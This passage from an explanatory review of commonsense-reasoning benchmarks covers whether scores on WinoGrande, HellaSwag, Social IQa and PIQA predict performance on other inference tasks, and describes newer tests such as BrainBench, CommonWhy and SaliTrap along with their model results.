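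Training a model on the training items can teach it patterns in the options, though this isn't cheating in the way that training on the test answers would be. DeBERTa got 57.2% of the answers right from those patterns alone.

### Whether scores predict performance elsewhere

If a benchmark measures a general ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need the same ability. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 open models from six families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared four commonsense benchmarks and a revised version of each:

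- **WinoGrande** and WinoWhat, which paraphrases its sentences
- **HellaSwag** and GoldenSwag, a filtered subset
- **Social IQa** and a version without the items that reviewers had judged faulty
- **PIQA**, which tests physical common sense, and a paraphrased version, PIQA-RUP

They then tested the models on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. For every test, the model assigned a probability to each option, and they counted the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as its answer. This method avoids the formatting problems that may have affected Qwen2.5 above, but it prevents models from reasoning in writing.

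Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a simple correlation could reflect general ability. Gevers and Daelemans therefore took account of model size and scores on three other tests: BLiMP (grammar), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) and three mathematical subjects from MMLU-Redux. They fitted a statistical model to five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. They judged the predictions by

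*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a model's actual score, *ŷ* the predicted score and *ȳ* the average. A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average for every model gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

The table shows where the commonsense scores improved predictions beyond what size and the three control tests achieved. Gevers and Daelemans used both accuracy and macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight.

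| Task | What the model must work out | Items | Better predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether physical events make sense | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, modestly |
| Implicature | What a statement suggests | 121 | Macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | 64 | Macro-F1 only |
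| TimeDial | Which time fits a conversation | 60 | Accuracy only |
| CEI | How a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm is present | 100 | No |

When Gevers and Daelemans added the commonsense scores, *R*² rose from −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. These are useful gains, but a different analysis weakens the case even for these two tasks. When they controlled for model size, model family and the other tests together, no correlation between a single benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models and so many controls, that analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

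Choosing a model by its benchmark score would also have worked poorly. A model's rank among the 23 differed by an average of about six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with an expected 7.7 if the rankings were unrelated. On average, at most about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in the top three on a given task.

Revising the benchmarks didn't improve the predictions, and in one case it made them worse. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, while the correlation for its revised version, WinoWhat, was 0.35. Repairs are still useful because they correct wrong gold answers, but a cleaner benchmark isn't necessarily a better predictor of how a model performs on other tasks.

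A benchmark's subject was also a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Across all pairs, benchmarks and tasks with matching subjects, such as Social IQa and a social task or PIQA and a physical one, were *less* closely related than those without.

Some of the weak results may come from small tasks. With 31 items, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, which could hide almost any relationship. Size can't be the whole explanation, because TRIP and SARC7 have about the same number of items and gave opposite results. The study also used models older and weaker than the current best and included no passage-based benchmark. Cosmos QA scores might relate more closely to performance on tasks about motives and consequences in longer texts, but that would need testing.

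Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 96.6% on OpenBookQA's science questions and LLaMA-2-7B scored 54.4%. But the two models scored almost the same, 75.2 and 75.0, on a measure of how well a model agrees with people about everyday statements and predicts what others think. Most of the other models they compared were closer to the expected pattern, in which models that do better on one test also do better on the other. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on one score, but it doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated.

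### Newer tests of unstated inference

Commonsense reasoning seems to attract less research than it did. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, includes only two on common sense from 2025, compared with 19 on mathematics. The counts depend on which papers it covers, but they may help explain why so few new models have Cosmos QA scores. Researchers who still build commonsense tests have mostly looked for questions that are easy for people but misleading for models.

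*BrainBench* (2026) has 100 short brainteasers in 20 categories. The best of eight leading models scored 80.3%, and accuracy in the hardest categories averaged 40%. Each category has only about five questions, so those averages can suggest weaknesses but can't measure them precisely.

*CommonWhy* (2026) asks "why" questions without answer options. It lists one or more reference causes for each question and uses GPT-4o to judge whether a model's explanation is logically equivalent to any of them. Chandak and colleagues suggested using several references in this way for questions with more than one right answer, but a good explanation missing from the list would still be marked wrong.

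*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, the most detailed of these tests. In its opening example, someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash wants to get their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive. The question leaves unstated that the car has to be at the car wash, and Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is short.

SaliTrap's 1,145 items each contain a request that can't work, along with numbers that could prompt a calculation. Some involve a tool that lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others involve an impossible setting, a violation of time or biology, or a substitute that the rules don't allow, such as a photograph of banknotes as payment. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the problem and doesn't go on to give a plan.

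| Model | Avoided the trap | Never noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% |

These scores are low partly by design. Experts wrote the first examples, and language models produced more and checked that each still contained its trap. Wu and colleagues then tested a strong model on every item, kept the items it failed, and had the easy ones rewritten to hide the trap better. This is adversarial filtering again, with rewriting added. The items may be much easier for newer models, and, as Wu and colleagues point out, the results can't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

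Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. They took questions where four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and prompted the models again. When the new prompt pointed out the trap or asked only about the underlying fact, each model corrected more than 90% of these responses. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the misleading question suppresses it.

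That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which covered only cases where the model had already identified the problem and so had shown some of the relevant knowledge. The same four models never identified the problem in 29% to 60% of their responses, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask about those again. Asking for the underlying fact in those cases would better test whether the models had the relevant knowledge.
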